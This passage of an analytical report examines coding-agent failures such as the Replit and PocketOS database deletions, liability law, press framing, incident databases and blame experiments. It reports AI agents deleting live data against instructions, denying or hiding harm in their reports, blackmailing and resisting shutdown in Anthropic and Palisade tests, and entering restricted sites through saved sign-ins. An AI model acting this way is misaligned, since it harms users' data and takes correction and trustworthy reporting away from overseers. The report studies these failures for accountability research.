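Courts and legislators have begun to limit what a company can blame on its AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. His loss was purely economic, but careless misinformation is an established exception to the rule against recovering such losses. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't settle what a developer might owe, because Air Canada was only using the chatbot.

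California has ruled out a similar excuse by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, so blaming a customer for giving an agent the wrong permissions may still work as a defence. If the law affects how companies explain failures at all, it probably makes them more likely to blame users.

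The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people and businesses prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. This was five months before Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data, so companies' explanations for the coding-agent failures described earlier can't have caused the withdrawal.

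The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* became law in 2024. It replaces a directive from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. Software counts as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. An older agent may also be covered if an update changes it substantially, because the directive treats such an update as a new product.

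Several provisions weaken the explanations and contract terms that vendors have relied on:

- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.
- Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.
- If the technology is too complex for a claimant to prove a defect without excessive difficulty, it is enough to show that a defect is likely.
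- Contracts can't exclude or limit liability. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, quotes consumer terms under which people use Replit "entirely at your own risk". That clause would not defeat a claim under the directive.

heise online's *Software providers beware* adds that claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, and that an €85 million limit on liability for death and injury has gone. User error survives in a weaker form, since a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was negligent. Patching keeps some protection as well. As under the American rule, releasing an update doesn't by itself prove that the previous version was defective, but the manufacturer is liable for defects that its updates introduce.

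None of this would have helped SaaStr or PocketOS, even in Europe. Only natural persons can claim, and purely economic loss isn't enough. The directive covers lost data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes. Its rule for physical property excludes only things used exclusively for work, so it covers a laptop that someone uses for both work and family. The EU says the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. There may also be nothing to claim if the victim can restore the data from a backup at no cost.

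If an agent erased a freelance designer's whole drive, as Google's Antigravity did with one user's, she could claim under the directive for the cost of recovering her family photographs, but not her clients' designs. For the designs, she would have to rely on her contract or on national law, which the directive leaves in place. The directive does cover medically recognised psychological harm, so a person whose delusions a flattering chatbot had made worse might have a claim under it, while a company that lost its entire database would not.

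## Press coverage and official comment before July 2026

Lemkin and Crane had little to gain from suing, but both posted their stories on X, and reporters soon covered them. Most of the headlines describe a misbehaving machine rather than defects and repairs, which suggests that the developers' explanations did not persuade the press.

### "Rogue", "panicked", "confessed"

*Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built from news reports, collects five articles about the Replit deletion. Two of the headlines use the phrase "goes rogue", two describe the AI as lying, and The Register's uses the phrase "fibs galore". None calls the deletion a bug. The database automatically classifies the event as unintentional and files it under "lack of capability or robustness".

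Some of this coverage also got the facts wrong. One of the five headlines says the agent deleted a codebase, but it deleted a database. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* reports that the agent erased the data and then denied it. But according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked. Its false statement was about whether he could recover the data.

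Coverage of PocketOS nine months later was similar. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* both used "rogue", and Tom's Guide called the agent's logic "chilling". Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, called the agent a "digital culprit" that then wrote an apology. The word "confession" came from the customer, Crane, who put "It Confessed in Writing" in the title of his post. Live Science used the verb in its headline, and by 6 May the Cape Argus (2026) in South Africa was printing long extracts. A few headlines were plainer. Good Morning America's *AI agent error causes mayhem at tech company* (2026) used "error", and one of the three headlines in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* describes only an agent deleting a database in nine seconds.

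Fewer than twenty articles about two deletions can illustrate how reporters wrote, but they can't establish how common this language was.

Fortune (2025) and Tom's Hardware both told the Replit story in the same order: the deletion, the agent's admission that it had panicked, the chief executive's new safeguards, and the customer's reaction. Both articles present the agent as the culprit and Replit as the company that brought it under control. Tom's Hardware announced a rogue AI at the top of its article but accepted the company's repairs near the end, so an alarming headline doesn't mean that the reporter rejected the company's account.

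No vendor did this in the early PocketOS stories, so those stories mostly reported Crane's accusations against Railway and Cursor. Computing followed the accusations with the opposite view, under the heading "Problem between desk and chair", an old help-desk joke that blames the user.

SFist reports that Replit attributed the agent's false statement about recovery to "hallucination", the usual term for a model stating something untrue as fact. The term describes the type of error, but not its cause or how to prevent it.

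One reader of Tom's Hardware asked how an AI could "panic" and whether people shouldn't "still just call those 'bugs'". Another asked why AI companies add obvious guardrails only after something goes wrong. For the first reader, "bug" was a more critical word than "panic", because a product's maker is responsible for its bugs. Calling a failure a bug can reassure people that it will be fixed, but also rules out blaming the software as though it were an employee.

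### What a model's confession is worth

Reporters inferred a good deal from the PocketOS agent's reply to Crane. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) concluded that the AI knew it was breaking its own guidelines and "pressed ahead anyway". But the passage the article had just quoted, taken at face value, describes a wrong guess. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test system, and that it hadn't checked.

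The rule about destructive commands is also narrower than some of the coverage suggests. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* quotes it as forbidding destructive *git* commands. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. Farrant left out the word "git" and wrote that the agent had disregarded a safeguard against destructive commands in general. The agent does seem to have broken another instruction it quoted, never to guess.

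Research on models' explanations gives more general reasons for caution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the example questions in a prompt always listed the correct answer first. The models began to favour the first option, but when researchers asked why, the models generally gave a rationalisation that didn't mention the pattern. In later experiments, models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. In psychology experiments from the 1970s, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably hadn't caused them.

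*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets two conditions for trusting what a model reports about itself. The report must be accurate, and it must arise from the process it describes. To study the difference, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models in which one model's report about a task was faithful and the other's was not. The PocketOS confession meets the first condition in part, since Railway confirmed the deletion. But the coverage doesn't test whether the agent's stated motive, to "fix" a credential mismatch, came from the process that produced the command. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models can give contradictory explanations when a question is rephrased, so asking the agent again in different words might have produced a different motive.

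*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can sometimes report their internal states accurately, but it warns that their apparent introspection is often an illusion.

The circumstances of these confessions made them even less reliable. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had asked Replit's agent for a grovelling apology letter to the company's support staff. Tom's Hardware describes an apology email written at Lemkin's request the day before he discovered the deletion. If that is the same letter, the conversation already contained an apology written on request when he demanded an explanation. Gizmodo's writer wrote that such a forceful confession from a chatbot would make him worry that the mistake was his own. That worry seems reasonable, since models readily tell users what they want to hear.

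### Who is missing from the headline

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that phrases such as "the AI decided" shift responsibility away from the developers and operators who control the system. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* criticizes NBC's report on Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 for the same reason. NBC attributed statements to Grok, although xAI had posted the explanation. The essay calls this a gift to executives, because Musk has less to answer for if journalists write as though Grok acted alone.

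In the deletion cases, the phrase "goes rogue" leaves out Replit's shared database and Railway's instant deletions, although many of the articles mention at least one of these further down. It also leaves out the customer's part. PC Gamer quotes Crane conceding, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

It is less clear whether this language changes what readers believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either anthropomorphic or plain wording. Before and after reading, participants ranked who was responsible for various harms and said whether humans might lose control of AI. The wording made little or no difference. A separate group changed its views after reading an openly alarming text, so the experiment could detect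 a shift. It had 815 usable responses across all groups.

That is decent evidence against a large immediate effect, but the main texts were neutral explainers. A story about an agent destroying a company's records, or years of such stories, might affect readers differently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that readers forget the company behind the AI. Its participants tended to hold developers responsible even when they saw the AI as a main cause of the harm.

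### What larger studies of the coverage found

No published study appears to have coded press coverage of agent failures specifically. The closest is Richards, Benn and Zilka's *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 linked reports in the AI Incident Database. They categorised the developers, the deployers and the people harmed, and two of them cross-checked the labels for harm. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged as having a response.

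Most of those tags were wrong. Only five reports contained an official, proactive response from a developer or deployer. Companies more often answered questions from journalists or regulators, and they frequently blamed the user or a third party. After a sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. In the official responses, companies said they intended to learn from the failure but didn't explain what they would do differently.

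The sample comes from March 2025, four months before Lemkin lost his data, and consists almost entirely of English-language reports. Still, demand for new laws in the sample seemed strongest after incidents in which nobody could identify the developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes. We'd expect this if promises of a fix calm people down, because in these incidents no company was there to make one. But some of the deepfakes were fake nude images of schoolgirls, which is enough to explain why parents demanded a law.

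A larger study of ordinary AI news shows how unusual "panicked" was. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles that 15 outlets published between 2022 and 2024. Software picked out 1,631 articles centred on language models and 2,188 sentences in which a model was the grammatical subject, and researchers then coded those sentences by hand. About 45% of the articles on language models presented the technology as something that acts, but only 8.8% described it as having a mind, and the researchers found none that described it as having feelings. Reporters covering the Replit deletion could take the word "panicked" from the agent itself. *AnthroScore* (2024) found more human-like descriptions of AI in news headlines than in the abstracts of research papers, including those of papers the articles cited.

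Two smaller studies examined leading American newspapers. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that coverage in three dailies was mostly cautious, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. A story about a repair could easily rely on the vendor alone, because usually no one else knows what it changed. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news emphasises caution more than innovation or collaboration. Caution may be stronger there than elsewhere, which would make American headlines a poor guide to what officials in other countries were reading.

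### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

In May 2025 Anthropic published a test result alongside its new model, Claude Opus 4. Researchers had given the model fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, put the threat in the headline and explained just below it that the scenario was fictional.

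A month later Anthropic reported similar tests on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Willison reproduces a chart that puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 95%, while Fortune gives 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a more extreme scenario, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. This led to headlines like FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*. The FOX 29 article also quotes the researchers' explanation that the models behaved this way when "we closed off ethical options".

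Anthropic called the emergency-alert test "extremely contrived". It had published an alarming result about its own product and was also supplying the main reason to discount it. It answered the criticism that the test was artificial by saying that models from every developer it tested had misbehaved, so one company's training wasn't the cause. It also released its methods so that others could check the findings. The result across developers is a good reply to anyone who thinks Claude was an exception, but it doesn't show how often an agent in a real office would find compromising emails, face replacement, and have no honest way to object.

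*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) returned to these results. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic believed the original cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the test. This presents a laboratory result as a fixable bug, with a known cause, a change in training and a test that the product now passes.

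Journalists reported the announcement differently. heise online wrote that the problem was "now considered solved". The Jerusalem Post included the perfect scores but added that Anthropic still regarded this kind of misbehaviour as an active safety problem. The Jerusalem Post's report was more accurate, because a model that stops blackmailing people in the original scenario may still be untrustworthy in a new one. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) later described four more kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

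### Models that avoided being shut down

Thorstad describes a simpler test by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave 13 models a series of maths problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the researchers warned the model that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

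The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they added that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task, and was still 2% when they told it to put shutdown above everything else.

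Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of arguments for existential risk from AI, doesn't find the first result surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that this was one study of one harmless task, and that the persistent resistance came mainly from a single model. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found that they could eliminate the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Giving the reason for the shutdown worked too, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the model. This counts against the idea that the models wanted to survive.

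Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and denies only that this tells us much about what they would do when a catastrophe was at stake. The best reply is to rely on the finding he accepts. It means that a model may carry on with its task after being told to stop, as Replit's agent did during Lemkin's second code freeze, which is useful to know when deciding whether to give an agent access to a live database.

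### What officials had in front of them

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from the news. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. An AI system generated that summary, and a notice warns readers not to treat it as the official view of the OECD or its member countries.

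In June 2026, ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, cited the PocketOS deletion as a warning. It explained the deletion with the agent's own statement that it had ignored its guardrails, so it didn't need an explanation from a vendor. ICAEW regulates accountants and has no authority over AI developers.

By July 2026, officials in Poland, Brussels and the United States had challenged companies' public statements about Grok and ChatGPT or used those statements as evidence against the companies.

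Government concern about AI also had older and broader sources than these events. Thorstad's examples of policymakers worrying about existential risk date from 2023, and his examples of legislation date from 2022 and 2024, so the blackmail and shutdown tests can't have prompted any of them. At the end of the PocketOS story, Farrant mentions that bankers and governments were warning about cybersecurity after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. They were worried about what a powerful new system might make possible, which a repair to Railway's delete command did not address.

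A minister who never mentioned PocketOS may have found the fix reassuring, but may equally never have heard of the deletion.

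## Incident databases: how often agents failed and whether fixes held

Besides news coverage, officials could consult public databases of AI incidents, several of which now focus on agents. Their totals differ enormously, and none shows how often failures recurred after a company announced a fix. The best evidence on recurrence comes from researchers who recreated the incidents and ran them again.

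### Real harm and demonstrated weaknesses

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) present 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*, covering events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, press reports and legal records, and merged 115 duplicates. They included an event only if it had a web page they could open and a verbatim quotation establishing what had happened. It also had to involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. They left out deepfakes and most cases of people coaxing a chatbot into saying something forbidden.

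The registry separates realised harm, where a person or organisation suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone showed only that harm was possible. The deletion by Replit's agent counts as realised harm. The malicious email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data counts as demonstrated capability, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
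|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone found and disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Only 184 of the 487 records (38%) describe realised harm. Most of the records describe weaknesses, so the full total is not a count of damage. The 38% doesn't measure risk, because it depends on how many flaws researchers happened to publish.

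The 92 failures without an attacker include physical machines and cases where the AI took no action. Only 38 of them involve generative AI systems that acted, and 34 of those resulted in realised harm. This is the closest the registry comes to a count of agent mishaps, and 34 in almost five years is very few. One curator assigned the labels and a second person checked them without labelling the records independently, so agreement between independent coders was not measured. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

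### Why the totals differ

Other researchers looking for roughly the same thing found far more cases. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, identified 62 incidents since January 2025 in which an agent did real harm without an attacker. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, counted 188 between September 2023 and May 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, filtered 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub about coding models and confirmed 547 safety failures, most of which newspapers would not report.

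Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells security products, and I would treat their count with some caution. They started from 7,246 records, used an Anthropic model to sort them, and reviewed the results by hand. Their three main categories add up to 218 cases rather than 188, perhaps because some cases belong to more than one. They also list three separate runaway bills of $47,000 each. I suspect these are versions of one story, though three customers may have lost the same amount.

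In the OECD's news-based monitor, software groups articles into events, and language models sort the events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible harm) and irrelevant events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that articles appearing more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate event, so the monitor can count a long-running story more than once. Conversely, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry for a study of nearly 700 cases.

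The AI Incident Database handles duplicates better because its editors group press reports by incident. Its *AI agent systems* page lists 34 reports under a single espionage campaign. But the database covers much more than agents. One recent entry concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman. The database's yearly totals, which RockCyber gives as 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, are therefore a poor measure of agent failures.

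The counts also depend on what companies disclose. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the independent AI evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that published nothing would appear to have no failures on such a list. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, far more than any of these catalogues contains.

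Most of the counts rose steeply in 2026. Wang and colleagues found 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects users' posts on X, logged more than 300 cases in July, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). But people were also using agents much more, and the July break-in at Hugging Face may have made them more willing to post about failures. Without knowing how often people used agents, nobody can tell whether agents became more or less reliable.

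*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) is a rare study that measures failures against a known total, 20,574 real coding sessions. In about 90% of the episodes where an agent departed from what the developer wanted, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, were in the most serious class, which includes rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. That is roughly one for every 1,900 sessions. The true rate is probably higher, because some damage would have appeared after the recorded session. Even at the measured rate, a million sessions would produce more than 500 failures of this class.

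### Money, downtime and lost files

Kumar and colleagues created fields for financial loss and reversibility, but too few sources reported either for the data to be usable. Narrower collections give a better idea of severity.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures they studied high or critical, and 170 involved data loss. Their top rating is for immediate, irreversible harm, yet one of their examples is a $2,400 cloud bill. A developer had asked Claude Code to set up a database for development work, and the agent chose an enterprise-grade one at $375 a month, which the developer noticed six months later. An unexpected bill for one person would probably not lead legislators to act.

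Halamish and Tokarev describe a coding agent that spent $4,200 in three hours by retrying the same task, and a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital in 17 days. Wang and colleagues include an agent that accidentally sent a stranger $441,000 in cryptocurrency, though one headline they cite puts the transfer at $250,000.

Sources also differ on downtime at PocketOS, where the OECD entry gives a 30-hour outage and Halamish and Tokarev say recovery took more than two days. Halamish and Tokarev rarely say how many people an incident affected, and they mention no deaths or injuries. The largest figure they give is 3.7 million customer records that a Sears chatbot exposed, but their description points to a misconfigured database, not an agent's decision.

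*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) has the best data on reversibility, from 207 reports of incidents and exploits involving files. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described total or partial permanent loss. The true share is probably lower, because people with good backups have less reason to complain publicly. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened, so the famous cases in which agents confessed seem to be unusual.

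Incident databases can misdescribe even well-known cases. The AI-generated text in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his database.

### Whether the fixes held

The catalogues record announced remedies more often than their results. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) extracted responses to AI failures from 6,893 news articles and had to add a category called "Avoidance & Denial" to an existing taxonomy. Its method classifies the responses but doesn't test whether any of them worked.

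Wang and colleagues tested 96 reported incidents by turning them into 108 offline simulations. Almost all the simulations had a matched control that lacked only the cause given in the incident report. The researchers used ordinary code, not a language model, to check whether harm had occurred.

In their version of the Replit deletion, an agent has to repair a search function during a code freeze. The project's tests use the production database and recreate one of its tables, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes 1,206 records. Current models wiped the records in about half the sessions. In the control, the tests used a temporary database, and the records survived all 15 sessions. Some of the details are reconstructed, but the control closely resembles Replit's main fix, which suggests that separating the databases works.

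That repair protects only Replit's customers. Agents in other companies' products kept acting on the wrong database, folder or drive, and coding agents account for 21 of the 25 incidents that Wang and colleagues label "wrong target". Across all the simulations, five current models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Differences between the simulations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained only 2%. Switching to a rival's model may therefore reduce harm much less than changing what the agent can access.

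Australia began an official inquiry in September 2026 after one of OpenAI's agents got into government-run health websites, including one for Medicare statistics. This was one of the newest incidents and among the easiest to repeat in simulation. Models used a browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions.

Newer models have stopped making some mistakes. Only older or weaker models repeated 23 of the incidents, including the cryptocurrency transfer. Another simulation involves the empty placeholders that a computer keeps for files stored in Apple's cloud. An agent copies the placeholders as if they were the files, then deletes the originals. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both did this in every session. Anthropic's later model Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided it, along with four other failures that most of the earlier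 models had repeated. Wang and colleagues could test that model on only 63 of the simulations, partly because Anthropic's safety filter blocked many of the others.

A patch can also fail because it blocks only one form of an action. When researchers tested defences taken from incident reports or vendors' fixes, harm fell to between 1% and 7% of sessions. They then changed the form of the action so that it no longer matched the check. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, harm rose from 5 of 144 sessions to 30 of 69 despite checks such as lists of permitted actions and spending limits.

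A flaw in Cursor shows how much the design of a patch matters. The flaw arises when an attacker changes an outside tool that a user has already approved. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 simulated sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the software compared the tool's full description with the approved version before every use. A vendor could truthfully announce either design as "we now require approval".

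The researchers devised these evasions themselves, so they show how a patch might fail, not how often patches have failed in practice. The catalogues don't link incidents to earlier fixes. Of the cases described earlier, Grok is the clearest example of a failure returning at the same company, since xAI promised new controls in May 2025 and had a worse episode in July.

### Telling a model's error from a permissions error

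Ezell and colleagues propose investigating such failures the way aviation investigators do, by tracing an accident back through a chain of causes. Investigators would look for mistakes in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, and then for what led to those mistakes. The causes could lie in the system, such as its training or scaffolding, or in the context, such as an unclear task or excessive access to tools. Investigators would need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools. For a deletion like PocketOS's, those records could help distinguish between the possible explanations as follows.

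| Record | Points to the model if | Points to permissions or other software if |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log, including the agent's reasoning | The agent had read that the data was live | Nothing it had read identified the data as live |
| System prompt and scaffolding | An instruction to ask first reached the model intact | The software dropped the instruction or skipped a check |
| Tool documentation and access settings | The agent could see the limits on its authority and ignored them | The token allowed more than its owner could reasonably know |

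One event can fall under both columns. Wang and colleagues examined 208 harmful sessions. They returned to the first harmful step in each and had the same model choose again with one thing changed. In 53 sessions, a warning about the hazard at least halved the harm whether it came early or late, which suggests the agent hadn't noticed the danger. In 63, removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure to take it, had the same effect. In another 42, the model saw the hazard and went ahead anyway; 37 of these involved DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash. "Bad permissions" accurately describes only some of these failures.

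Outsiders can rarely run this kind of test on a real incident, because public reports seldom include the model's version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or what the agent read just before it acted. In 390 of their 487 records, Kumar and colleagues found no information on how safeguards had performed. The agent's own account is a poor substitute, since Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

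Amazon's Kiro outage shows what records are missing. Wang and colleagues simulated an agent deleting and recreating an environment, and the model they tested most heavily did no harm in 30 sessions. But the simulation had to guess what Kiro had seen beforehand, so the result doesn't show that the Financial Times was wrong or support Amazon's explanation of "user error—not AI". Amazon's unpublished internal report may contain the records that would settle the question.

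## Experiments on explanations, blame and support for rules

Most people who hear about an agent failure know little about it beyond the company's explanation. Experiments can test whether such explanations change people's opinions by giving similar groups different accounts of the same event and comparing their answers.

Prahl and Goh (2021) did a more limited study, reviewing 23 AI failures, what the companies said afterwards, and how the media covered them. They found that several standard crisis responses could also work for AI failures, while others tended not to. They also noticed a newer strategy, in which a company takes advantage of uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system. But companies choose their own responses, and it is easier to be frank about a minor fault. If frank companies get more favorable coverage, the smaller fault may be the reason.

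### Blaming the algorithm

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, assigned explanations at random. In one experiment, 251 people recruited online read about the recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles over a cruise-control defect. Those who read that an algorithm had made the mistake rated the brand 4.59 on average, and those who read that employees had made it rated the brand 4.17. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which researchers usually call small. In another experiment, 157 people could donate part of a $1.50 payment to charity through a company that had published an offensive advertisement. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

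A company seems to fare better when people think its software caused a failure. But this advantage disappeared when the software was more like a modern agent. An investment program called "Charles" damaged its company's reputation about as much as a human manager did. The same was true of a machine-learning algorithm at Twitter (4.21, against 4.20 for employees) and an algorithm that chose clothes by interacting with the customer. When the task was judging university applicants' personalities, people reacted worse to the algorithm than to human staff. Coding agents learn from data, converse with their users and often have names, so blaming the AI may protect their makers very little.

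One of the experiments also tested promises of repair. Srinivasan and Abi told 368 people about the same Fiat Chrysler recall and said the company would increase either managerial or technological supervision.

| Who made the mistake | Technological supervision promised | Managerial supervision promised |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.71 | 4.13 |
| Employees | 4.15 | 4.63 |

People preferred a remedy that matched the fault. Replit's remedy, separate databases, matched its fault, and so did Amazon's peer review, if one accepts that its engineers were to blame. Every group in the experiment heard about a remedy, so it can't show whether promising one helps. Participants in the earlier recall experiment read about the same defect without any promise, but they were different people at a different time, so the comparison is only suggestive. After an algorithm's mistake, the matching promise scored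 barely better than no promise (4.71 against 4.59), and the mismatched one scored worse. After an employee's mistake, the matching promise scored noticeably better than no promise (4.63 against 4.17).

All of these results concern attitudes to a brand. A customer might admire Replit for its quick repairs and still want a law requiring every vendor to separate test data from live data.

### One failure or a pattern

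Explanations might also affect whether people treat a failure as a sign of wider trouble. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this question, with 3,724 participants. In the first, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been mistakenly cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the error, and others that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, about a third of a standard deviation apart. The result was almost the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

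The apparent reason is that people think algorithms are similar to one another. When participants read that different states' algorithms came from different contractors and had little in common, their rating of expected failure fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the rating for a person. It fell more, from 5.39 to 4.30, in an experiment where a human would make the final decision in the second state. In a third experiment, with 299 people, participants gave a higher failure rating to another algorithm after an algorithm's error (5.14) than to another company after a company's error (4.21).

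These results are the best experimental evidence for the subtler version of the claim, that explanations keep people from treating separate failures as evidence against AI in general. A headline about a rogue AI may lead readers to distrust other AI systems, while a statement attributing the failure to one company's shared database or one customer's badly chosen token gives them a reason not to. But the experiments measured expectations about government benefits systems, not support for new rules.

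Longoni and colleagues regard this kind of generalising as a mistake because government algorithms come from many suppliers. It may be more accurate for coding agents, since the choice of model made little difference in Wang and colleagues' simulations. Readers who learn that a failure was peculiar to one vendor may end up with a less accurate picture than if they had generalised from it to agents in general.

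The political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who wrote the 1989 article on responsibility for national issues, also ran experiments with television news. Some viewers saw a report about an individual case, such as one poor family, and others saw a report about poverty as a general trend. Those who saw the individual case were more likely to hold poor people responsible for their poverty, while the general report directed attention to society and government. The effect varied from issue to issue. Most news of agent mishaps covers individual cases, such as the nine-second incident involving one founder's database. Iyengar's results suggest that this coverage would make readers less likely to look to government, even if the company said nothing. The findings of Longoni and colleagues suggest that the same readers might still conclude that other agents are unreliable. People could therefore distrust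 agents in general without thinking that a legislature should do anything about them.

### Where the blame goes

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to assign blame for an invented crime in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. In the first of five studies, 50 people rated the AI's blame at an average of 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, the averages were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user.

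A later study, with 159 people, added the developer to the scenario. In the version where the user had asked only for money, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants blamed the user less than before, although this version also said that the user had left the system unsupervised. They blamed the AI about as much as before. Another study left out the developer and divided the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its commands. Blame for the user fell from about 50 to 28. Participants seemed to blame the user less when they knew more about the developer or the AI's components.

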